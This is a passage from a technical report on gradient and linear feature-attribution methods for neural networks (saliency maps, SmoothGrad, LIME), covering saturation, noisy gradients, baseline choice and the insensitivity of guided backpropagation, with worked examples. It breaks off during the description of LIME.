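# Local gradient and linear attribution methods: how saliency maps, SmoothGrad, LIME and integrated gradients fail and can be manipulated

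## What it means to attribute a prediction to its inputs

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model and one input, and returns a number, called an attribution score, for each input feature, such as a pixel of a photograph, a word of a review or a column in a table of loan applicants. The score should express how much the feature mattered to that prediction. Four widely used methods are input gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and integrated gradients. Each uses the model's slopes or a linear function that approximates the model.

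Much of what goes wrong with these methods happens because modern neural networks are far from linear. Some of the confusion, however, comes from the word "mattered", which has at least three meanings. These give different numbers even for a function simple enough to work out by hand.

### A classifier as a function

Attribution methods treat a classifier as a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), the features, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits rather than probabilities to visualise classes, since a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' logits fall. Most later work also explains a logit, usually that of the predicted class. In this report,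 f(x) is the logit being explained.

An explanation is then a list of d scores, one per feature. For an image, each score can be shown at the position of its pixel. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the result an attribution map. It is typically a heatmap, with red for features that increase the output and blue for features that decrease it. When the scores are input gradients, the map is usually called a saliency map.

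### Slopes and plateaus

The gradient of f at a point is the list of its slopes there, one for each feature. For f(x1, x2) = 3x1 − 2x2, the gradient is (3, −2) at every input. A neural network's gradient generally varies with the input. A common type, the ReLU network, consists of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit's output is flat for negative z and rises linearly for positive z, so the whole network is a piecewise-linear function, a surface of flat facets that meet at creases. The gradient is constant within a facet and can jump at a crease.

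A very small ReLU network will serve as the running example:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.1 x2, explained at the input (2, 1).

The function f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.1x2 can be written as a ReLU network because min(x1, 1) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x1). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-unit network 1 − max(0, 1 − x1) to show a weakness of gradients. Its output rises with x1 until x1 reaches 1 and then stays level. At (2, 1), f equals 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and its gradient is (0, 0.1). Moving x1 from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 doesn't change f, but setting x1 to 0 lowers it to 0.1. Here x1 is saturated, meaning that its effect has levelled off, so its slope is zero although most of the output depends on it.

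The input loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting f, which can be the model's output or its loss (the error on a given example), as a height above the space of inputs. The network's weights stay fixed while the input varies, whereas the better-known loss landscape of deep learning shows how the loss varies with the weights. In the running example, the landscape is a ramp leading up to a plateau, with a slight tilt in the direction of x2.

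In real networks, the slopes can change much more abruptly. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) measured an image classifier's slopes along a line between two images that a person cannot tell apart. The classifier gave the correct class all the way, but the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, even relative to the largest slope in the image.

### Three meanings of importance

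Return to the question of whether x1 matters at (2, 1). The answer depends on which of these quantities one has in mind:

- **Sensitivity**: how much the output responds when the feature changes slightly. This is the slope.
- **Removal**: how much the output changes when the feature disappears or takes some other value.
- **Contribution**: how much of the gap between this output and the output at a reference input, the baseline, belongs to the feature. If the scores add up to exactly that gap, they satisfy completeness.

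Even without saturation, the input to which an output is most sensitive may not be the one that contributes most to it. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model for the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05 x1 + 10 x2. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the slopes, which favour the second investment by nearly ten to one. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but they serve different purposes. Slopes show how to change an output efficiently, as in the construction of adversarial examples (inputs with tiny alterations that change the prediction), but they are a poor guide to how much each input contributed to an existing output.

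Removal and contribution are easier to confuse, because they coincide whenever each feature acts separately, as in the running example. They differ once features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where the output is 1. Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to zero, so each gets a removal score of 1, and the two scores sum to twice the output. Contribution scores have to sum to 1, but there is more than one defensible way to divide that total. Integrated gradients assigns everything to x1, whose smaller value limits the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, gives each feature one half. It averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is "somewhat subjective",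 which seems right, since the function itself doesn't determine which is better.

| Meaning | min(x1, 1) + 0.1 x2 at (2, 1) | min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (slopes) | 0 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 |
| Removal (drop when one feature becomes 0) | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Contribution relative to (0, 0) | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0, or ½ and ½ |

Removal scores can also be too low when features are redundant. For min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1, 1), deleting either feature leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, although deleting both lowers the output to 0. Images contain a lot of this redundancy. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded the change in output, the resulting map centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

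*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can, in general, capture both sensitivity and contribution in a single set of scores. The running example shows the difficulty. Wherever x1 is greater than 1, the function is 1 + 0.1 x2, so scores that reflect only this local linear piece must be identical at (2, 1) and (2, 3). But the outputs there are 1.1 and 1.3, and the output at the baseline (0, 0) is 0, so complete scores would have to sum to 1.1 at the first point and 1.3 at the second.

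The different meanings might still give roughly similar answers on trained networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clean test of this in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos in weather research, and applied seven attribution methods to the network. Because the true equations are known, they also computed three sets of reference scores directly from them, without the network.

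The ten sets of scores fell into three groups: plain slopes, slopes weighted by the input (with some close relatives), and scores relative to a baseline chosen by the user. The correlation between plain slopes and input-weighted slopes was about zero (−0.08 to 0.02), and ignoring the signs raised it to at most 0.35. Each set of physical reference scores fell into the group with the matching formula, so a badly trained network cannot be the main reason for the disagreement. The system has only three variables, and the exact figures will not carry over to image models. But there is little reason to expect the groups to merge in larger models, because they follow from the definitions.

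### Absence, baselines and the data manifold

Removal and contribution both require a substitute for the missing feature, because a network with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 numbers and no number inherently means that a feature is missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features. Some insert a neutral value such as zero, some average the output over many possible values, and some train separate models without the feature.

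Contribution scores use a baseline to represent the absence of a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by analogy with blame. When we hold a cause responsible for an outcome, we implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, they suggest a black image as the baseline. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

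None of these baselines is neutral in every application. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this problem in photographs of skin lesions. Melanomas tend to be dark, so a black baseline barely differs from the lesion, and the lesion receives almost no score. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, report a similar difficulty with pressure recordings of the oesophagus. The absence of normal pressure waves can be the sign of disease, so an all-zero baseline can resemble a diseased recording more than a healthy one.

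Most possible inputs look nothing like real data. An image whose pixels are coloured at random will almost certainly look like static. Real photographs occupy a thin region of the input space called the data manifold, and points outside it are off-manifold. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, vary in only 26 to 43 independent directions, although each image consists of 150,528 numbers at the resolution used. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, the estimate is 7 to 13. These estimates depend on the estimator's settings, but they are so far below the number of values in an image that this hardly matters.

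*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with tabular data instead of images. Suppose a bank's data include each applicant's income and taxes, and taxes are always 0.4 times income. Every real applicant then lies on the line taxes = 0.4 × income. Setting taxes to zero to "remove" them, while leaving income unchanged, creates an applicant who cannot exist, and no training example constrains the model's output there. Slopes have the same problem, because they measure the effect of changing taxes alone, which also moves the applicant off the line. Geiger and colleagues point out that black, blurred and noisy baselines likewise lie far from the manifold of medical images, but add that the effect of such inputs on the quality of the scores is poorly understood.

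All of these quantities describe the model, but they are easily misread as facts about the world. Sarpong and Commey stress that an attribution score is generally not a causal effect. A large score for income means that the model's output depends on the income column in one of the above senses. It does not show whether a rise in someone's income would make them more likely to repay a loan.

### Where the four methods came from

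Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps based on input gradients for deep image classifiers in 2013, noting that Baehrens and others had applied a similar technique in 2010. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Of these methods, only input gradients are purely local, meaning that they depend only on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input. SmoothGrad depends on a wider region, set by the range of its noise, but it still measures sensitivity. In a regression test in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement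 Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), input gradients and SmoothGrad both gave three features with linear effects a score of about one regardless of the features' values, although their actual contributions varied with those values. The L in LIME stands for "local", but for text and images its altered copies lack whole words or patches, so it is closer to measuring the effect of removing features. Integrated gradients measures contribution, and its scores depend on points far from the input.

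### What people use the scores for

The most convincing use is debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Such a feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in this dataset but will fail elsewhere. After removing many such words, they trained a second classifier, which was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate than the original on a new set of web pages (69.0% against 57.3%).

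In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. After seeing the explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. This is a favourable case, because the flaw was planted and easy to spot once the snow was highlighted, and the students had all taken a machine learning course.

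Developers who use scores this way can check a suspicion by other means, such as deleting the suspect words and retraining. Such checks matter because scores may lack faithfulness, meaning they may not match what the model actually uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *AttributionLab* that a map can look reasonable while the network relies on other features, and that a strange-looking map can be accurate.

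Justifying decisions is a more demanding use. Sundararajan and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation. Anders and colleagues describe a bank that explains why it turned down a loan, both to give the customer feedback and to show that it did not rely on illegal criteria. They note that the law may sometimes require such an explanation. The choice among the three meanings matters here. If x1 in the running example were an applicant's income, a report of slopes would list income as irrelevant even though the score would fall sharply without it. The applicant, who usually has no access to the model, could not discover this, and the bank has an interest in how the explanation looks.

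## Input gradients: how a saliency map is computed and where it misleads

A saliency map requires a trained network, an input and a choice of class. For an image, Simonyan and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and pick the logit to explain, usually the highest.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find the slope of that logit with respect to every input value. This is backpropagation, which also supplies the slopes for training, except that here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels.
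3. Take the absolute value of each slope. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and the largest becomes the pixel's score.
4. Draw the scores as an image, with brighter pixels for higher scores.

The backward pass applies the chain rule, starting with a signal of 1 at the logit and multiplying it by the weights of each linear layer on the way back to the input. A ReLU passes the signal on unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, sends the whole signal to the position that held that value. One pass gives the slopes for all pixels, so a saliency map takes about as much computation as a training step on one image.

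In the running example, the first term is 1 − max(0, 1 − x1). At (2, 1) the ReLU's input is −1, so the unit blocks the signal and the slope for x1 is 0. At (0.5, 1) the input is 0.5, so the signal passes through. It is multiplied by −1 for the minus sign in front of the ReLU and by −1 again for the −x1 inside, so the slope is 1.

The last two steps change what a viewer sees. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background can have negative slopes where a bright ball on a dark background has positive ones, so on ordinary photographs the absolute value gave them clearer pictures. In MNIST the digits are always white, so the sign is informative. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because the absolute value merges evidence for a class with evidence against it. A few pixels also tend to have far larger slopes than the rest. Unless the programmer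 caps them, for instance at the 99th percentile, the map can come out almost entirely black.

Saliency maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues entered a localisation contest with a network that had learned only from image labels. They treated the 5% of pixels with the highest scores as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as background, then used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to classify the rest. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, while the winner, which had more supervision, failed on 29.9%. An error rate of 46.4% is respectable for a by-product of classification. The segmentation step helped, though, since the highest-scoring pixels may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

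### The linear approximation behind the map

Simonyan and colleagues justify the map by starting with a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given input x0 a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a function that is:

f(x) ≈ f(x0) + g·(x − x0),

where g is the gradient at x0. Collecting the constants gives g·x + b, with b = f(x0) − g·x0. The saliency map shows the sizes of the entries of g and leaves out b.

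For the running example at (2, 1), g = (0, 0.1) and b = 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, so the approximation is 1 + 0.1 x2. It gives the correct output of 1.1, but 1.0 of that comes from the constant term, which belongs to no feature. The map therefore gives x1 a score of zero, although x1 contributes 1.0 of the 1.1.

A common variant, "gradient times input", multiplies each slope by the value of its feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. The score of feature i is wi xi, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(0). In the investment example from the previous section, these scores are the actual contributions of the two investments.

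Multiplying the gradient by the input does not fix saturation, because a zero gradient still gives a score of zero. In the running example, the scores are 2 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which leaves 1.0 of the output unexplained. The scores do sum to the output for a ReLU network without bias terms, since such a network equals g·x at every input. Even then, individual scores can be poor estimates of the effect of removing an input. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), gradient times input gives scores of 1 and 0, but removing either input lowers the output by 1.

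On images, multiplying by the pixel values also means that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. Smilkov and colleagues note that if 0 encodes black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map where the slopes have none, so some of the extra sharpness may come from the photograph and not from the model.

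Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backward layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. Shrikumar and colleagues show that, in a network of piecewise-linear units, the basic version of this rule reduces to gradient times input. Each share is a fraction whose denominator is the next unit's activation, and these denominators cancel between consecutive layers, leaving only products of weights. Agreement between the two methods' maps is therefore not independent evidence for either.

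### Saturation

Functions without a ceiling can also saturate. Shrikumar and colleagues construct a small network in which a ReLU is on and the output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0. Moving both inputs to −1 switches the ReLU off and lowers the output to 0.1. The output's slope with respect to each input is then zero, although the two inputs together caused the whole drop. The sigmoid and tanh units that serve as gates in many recurrent networks have a similar problem, since their slopes are close to zero at high and low inputs, where a gate is firmly open or shut.

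They also found an apparent case in a trained network. It classified artificial 200-letter DNA sequences, which were positive only if they contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plot, gradient times input missed GATA altogether. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline, identified both patterns. This is one example chosen by people with a competing method, so it doesn't show how often such misses occur. But the network could hardly have separated the classes as well as it did using CAGATG alone, since negative sequences could contain that too.

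A predicted probability also flattens out near 1, so its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Explaining the logit instead avoids this, but it doesn't fix saturation inside the network. Logits also have a weakness, because they can all shift by the same amount without changing any probability.

Sarpong and Commey regard saturation as a mismatch between question and method, in which someone wants to know a feature's overall effect but uses a tool that measures its local slope. That seems right but incomplete. Zero is the correct slope for x1 at (2, 1), but a saliency map doesn't distinguish a feature the model ignores from one whose effect has levelled off, and users often want to know which it is.

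### Why the maps look noisy

On photographs, saliency maps tend to look like static clustered loosely around the object. Smilkov and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The network might really depend on scattered pixels, saturation might hide the important ones, or the gradients might fluctuate so quickly that their values at any one image mean little. More than one of these could be true, and there is some evidence for each.

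The fluctuations come from the creases in a ReLU network, the boundaries between its linear pieces, where at least one unit switches on or off. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the fluctuations worsen with depth. They built networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, gave them random weights, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from point to point, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one point was almost useless for predicting the slope at the next.

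They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have correlated gradients only through the active paths they share. Suppose each input switches on half the units in every layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the units in common. Then half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second. The shared fraction of active paths halves with each layer, so the correlation after L layers is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

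Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, letting the signal bypass the ReLUs. Balduzzi and colleagues show that skip connections, together with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's activations), slow the decay to roughly 1/√L. For a 100-layer network with both, and with each layer's contribution scaled down to a tenth, they predict a correlation of 0.7, whereas the equivalent plain network has a correlation indistinguishable from zero. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, behaved similarly. By 50 layers, the gradients had lost their structure in plain networks but kept it in networks with skip connections.

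This analysis is only indirect evidence about saliency maps. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. They analyzed networks before training, and they expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. The 1/2^L result also assumes that the two inputs share active units no more often than if coin flips decided which units were active, whereas two nearly identical photographs share far more. The best direct evidence for trained networks in this literature is still Smilkov and colleagues' measurement of one pixel's slopes, described earlier, which covers only a single short line through the input space.

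Later work also suggests that deep networks have fewer linear pieces than the exponential number possible in theory. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, at initialisation, the number of pieces a line through the input space crosses grows, on average, only in proportion to the number of neurons. It also finds that the number of pieces stays roughly constant during training. These counts don't measure how much the gradient changes at each boundary between pieces.

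#### Grain in the picture

A saliency map can be grainy even when the gradient doesn't change between nearby inputs. A linear classifier with irregular weights, for example, has a grainy map that is identical for every image. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the grain to operations that shrink the image inside the network. Max-pooling sends the backward signal to one position per window and nothing to the others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. An untrained network showed much the same pattern, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the signal evenly, reduced it. So at least part of the grain comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network has learned.

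They then filtered the fine grain out of the gradient and used the rest to predict the network's outputs near the original image. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, and clearly better than with a shuffled gradient or none. If the decision depended on scattered individual pixels, one would expect filtering to make the predictions worse than it did.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that grain in the map reflects a network's real reliance on fine, rapidly varying detail. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends, on four image datasets with ten random starts each. Smoother bends produced plain gradients with less fine grain. They also conclude that cleaning up the map afterwards amounts to explaining a different,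 smoother function.

I think these findings conflict less than they seem to. Taking a derivative magnifies rapid variation, as *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) states as a theorem. Adding a ripple, 0.001 sin(1000 x1), to the running example never changes the output by more than 0.001. But at x1 = 2 it changes the slope for x1 from 0 to −0.37, which is larger in magnitude than the slope of 0.1 for x2, and at x1 = 2.003 the slope is +0.23. The ripple is part of the function, as Mehrpanah and colleagues would insist, but it hardly affects how the output responds to input changes of noticeable size, which fits what Muzellec and colleagues found. It is still unclear how much of the grain on real networks is harmless in this way. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model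 or results from the method.

#### Slopes on irrelevant pixels

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether slopes can be nonzero at pixels that carry no information. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The network's accuracy barely changed, and its saliency maps were nonzero on the patch. They call such maps untruthful, which goes too far, because a nonzero slope means that the logit does respond to the patch, if only slightly. The experiment shows that the network had not learned to ignore a useless region completely. The maps correctly show this response, but they will mislead a reader who takes every bright pixel as evidence about the class.

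Training can also change how noisy the maps are. Bhusal and Alam (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, find that adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered inputs, makes the maps sparser and more stable when the input changes slightly. But it can also make the maps differ even when the predictions are the same and the logits are nearly the same.

### Cleaner maps from altered backpropagation

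Another way to get rid of noise is to alter the backward pass. Two early methods that do this, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, differ from the ordinary gradient only in how they treat a ReLU. DeconvNet blocks the signal from the layer above only if it is negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the unit was off.

| Unit's input | Signal from above | Gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
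|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting maps are much crisper, often with clear outlines of the object, but their values are no longer slopes of the model. In the running example, the signal reaching the ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it at every input. It gives x1 a score of 0 even at (0.5, 1), where the true slope is 1 and x1 drives most of the output.

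Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the crisp outlines come largely from the input image. They prove that, in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the image itself, whichever logit one chooses. The filters that respond to a small patch of the image all point roughly in its direction, in the sense that their dot product with the patch is positive. The ordinary gradient adds these filters up with positive and negative weights, which cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the random differences between the filters average out and the sum points towards the patch. A trained network does filter the image somewhat, for example by dropping patches without edges, but in much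 the same way for every class.

Their experiments on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, support this. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more under the plain gradient than under either altered method. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network misclassified it. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map still showed practically the same panda. Randomising the network's final dense layers, which turn visual features into a decision, hardly affected the guided map either.

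Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity, with a different cause, in a wider group of methods. Several of them, including a popular variant of LRP, pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a non-negative matrix. A long product of such matrices generally approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

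A two-unit example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer sends 60% of the first unit's score to the first unit below and 40% to the second, and sends 30% of the second unit's score to the first unit below and 70% to the second. The explanation for "cat" starts with scores of (1, 0), and the explanation for "dog" starts with (0, 1). After one layer the scores are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). After five they are (0.430, 0.570) and (0.428, 0.572), so the two explanations are practically the same. Negative entries can prevent this because they let signals cancel.

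Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 images with VGG-16 and a second large network. The methods that converged in this way gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, did not converge. Neither did the basic LRP rule, as expected, since it is equivalent to gradient times input. RectGrad did converge, although Kim and colleagues had proposed it as a cure for noisy maps and argued that the proof by Nie and colleagues does not apply to it. Some later fixes make the maps differ more between classes, but Sixt and colleagues found that these fixes mostly rescale regions of the map without changing its detail.

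Sixt and colleagues suggest that this defect went unnoticed because people tend to blame the network when an explanation looks odd, and because the usual test images contain only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right place. The defect may also be harmless in some applications. If low-level features in a brain scan are enough to indicate disease and nothing in the scan is evidence against it, a map that ignores the later layers can still mark the right tissue.

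Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defend the altered methods on other grounds. They prove a more general version of the image-recovery result, which also covers RectGrad and the positive-only LRP rule, but they interpret the maps as the input information that the network uses rather than as scores for the inputs. On that reading, insensitivity to the weights is expected. The maps may well be useful for studying what information is preserved from layer to layer, but they can't show why the model chose "cat" over "dog", since they would look the same for either class.

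### What the gradient gets right

The plain gradient avoids this last defect because it depends on the later layers and on the chosen class. It also correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, as a later section proves. For a ReLU network, the linear approximation is exact throughout the current linear piece. In the running example, 1 + 0.1 x2 still gives the right output if x1 is lowered from 2 to 1 and x2 changes by any amount. The approximation is wrong only when x1 is below 1. At (0.5, 1), for example, the approximation gives 1.1, but the function returns 0.6.

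In a real network, the linear piece around an image may be very small. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) finds relatively few pieces within a small radius of a data point, and that the distance to the nearest boundary grew and then shrank as a classifier trained. The linear approximation can still be useful past the first boundary if the gradient changes little there, but the gradient alone doesn't show where the approximation stops being useful.

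Slopes also show the combined effect of many small changes, which is easy to overlook because a saliency map draws attention to its brightest pixels. Suppose an image has 150,528 input values, each with a slope of magnitude 0.001. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit would raise it by about 1.5, as long as the slopes hold steady over that distance. That could be enough to change the prediction, even though no single pixel would stand out on the map.

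## Sampling around the input: SmoothGrad and LIME

A gradient describes the model at a single point, and in a deep network the gradient may be quite different a short distance away. SmoothGrad and LIME try to address this by running the model on many altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at those copies, while LIME fits a linear function to the model's outputs on them. In both methods, the user chooses how much the copies differ from the original, and this choice can change which feature ranks as most important.

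### How SmoothGrad works

Smilkov and colleagues compute a SmoothGrad map in three steps:

1. Make n copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen logit at each copy.
3. Average the n gradients.

The scores are (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εk), where εk is the noise in copy k. On ImageNet photographs, setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, though the ideal level varied from image to image. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference, so a SmoothGrad map takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain saliency map.

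Averaging removes rapid fluctuations in the slopes, such as those caused by the ripple 0.001 sin(1000 x1) in the previous section. The ripple's slope varies between −1 and 1. Noise with σ = 0.01 spreads the copies over several ripples, so the positive and negative slopes nearly cancel. This noise is far too small to move x1 from 2 to below 1, so it does not change the rest of the explanation.

Fifty copies may still be too few, because an average of 50 such slopes is typically off by about 0.1, as much as the slope for x2 itself. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 5,000 copies. A map can look stable long before its individual scores are accurate.

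### The gradient of a blurred model

With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function. Define

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

the average output over all possible noisy copies of x. This is a blurred version of the model (the blurring applies to its outputs, not to the photograph). Moving x by a small step moves every noisy copy by the same step, so the change in the average output is the average of the changes at the copies. Dividing by the size of the step gives

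∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)],

and the right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates. The argument requires a function without jumps, which includes every ReLU network. A SmoothGrad map is therefore an ordinary saliency map of f_σ, and Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that a cleaned-up map explains a smoother function than the model itself.

In the running example, the slope for x1 is 1 when x1 is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. The SmoothGrad score for x1 at (2, 1) is therefore the fraction of noisy copies in which x1 is below 1. The slope for x2 is 0.1 everywhere, so its score is 0.1 whatever the noise.

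| Noise σ | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Output of the blurred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

x2 ranks first until the noise level σ reaches about 0.78, and x1 ranks first above that. Each ranking is correct for the model blurred at that noise level, but neither follows from f alone. Adding more noise doesn't turn the scores into contributions either, because the score for x1 approaches 0.5 as σ grows, whereas x1 contributes 1.0 to the output relative to (0, 0). By then the blurred model's output is far from the prediction that the user wanted to explain.

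On photographs, SmoothGrad's noisy copies lie far from the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value from its minimum to its maximum moves the image by a distance of 1. Adding 10% noise to each of 150,528 values moves it by about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, and this distance hardly varies between copies. SmoothGrad therefore samples speckled photographs, never the region immediately around the original. The speckled photographs lie off the data manifold unless the training images had similar noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that training with noise also made the maps cleaner, and that the cleanest maps came from adding noise both during training and when computing the map.

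Some of the noisy copies aren't valid images, because the added noise gives a black pixel a negative value half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, and puts the share of this extra noise as high as 12.6%.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves on the plain gradient was visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 randomly chosen images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients, but noted that they had no ground truth to compare the maps against. A map could look more coherent because averaging removed meaningless ripples or because f_σ is a smoother function than f, and we can't tell which by inspecting the map. The blurring does limit how quickly the map can change as the input changes (see the section on defences).

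### How LIME works

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, uses only the model's outputs. It therefore works for random forests and other models that have no useful gradient. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Choose interpretable features. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For a table they are the columns, which the standard software first divides into ranges.
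2. Represent the original input as a string of ones, and create altered copies by switching some of the ones to zeros at random. A zero stands for a missing word or a greyed-out superpixel.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output. For a classifier this is usually the probability of the class, not the logit.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear function to the weighted outputs, using only a few of the features.
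6. Report the coefficients of the linear function as the attribution scores.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to choosing the linear function g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/w²).

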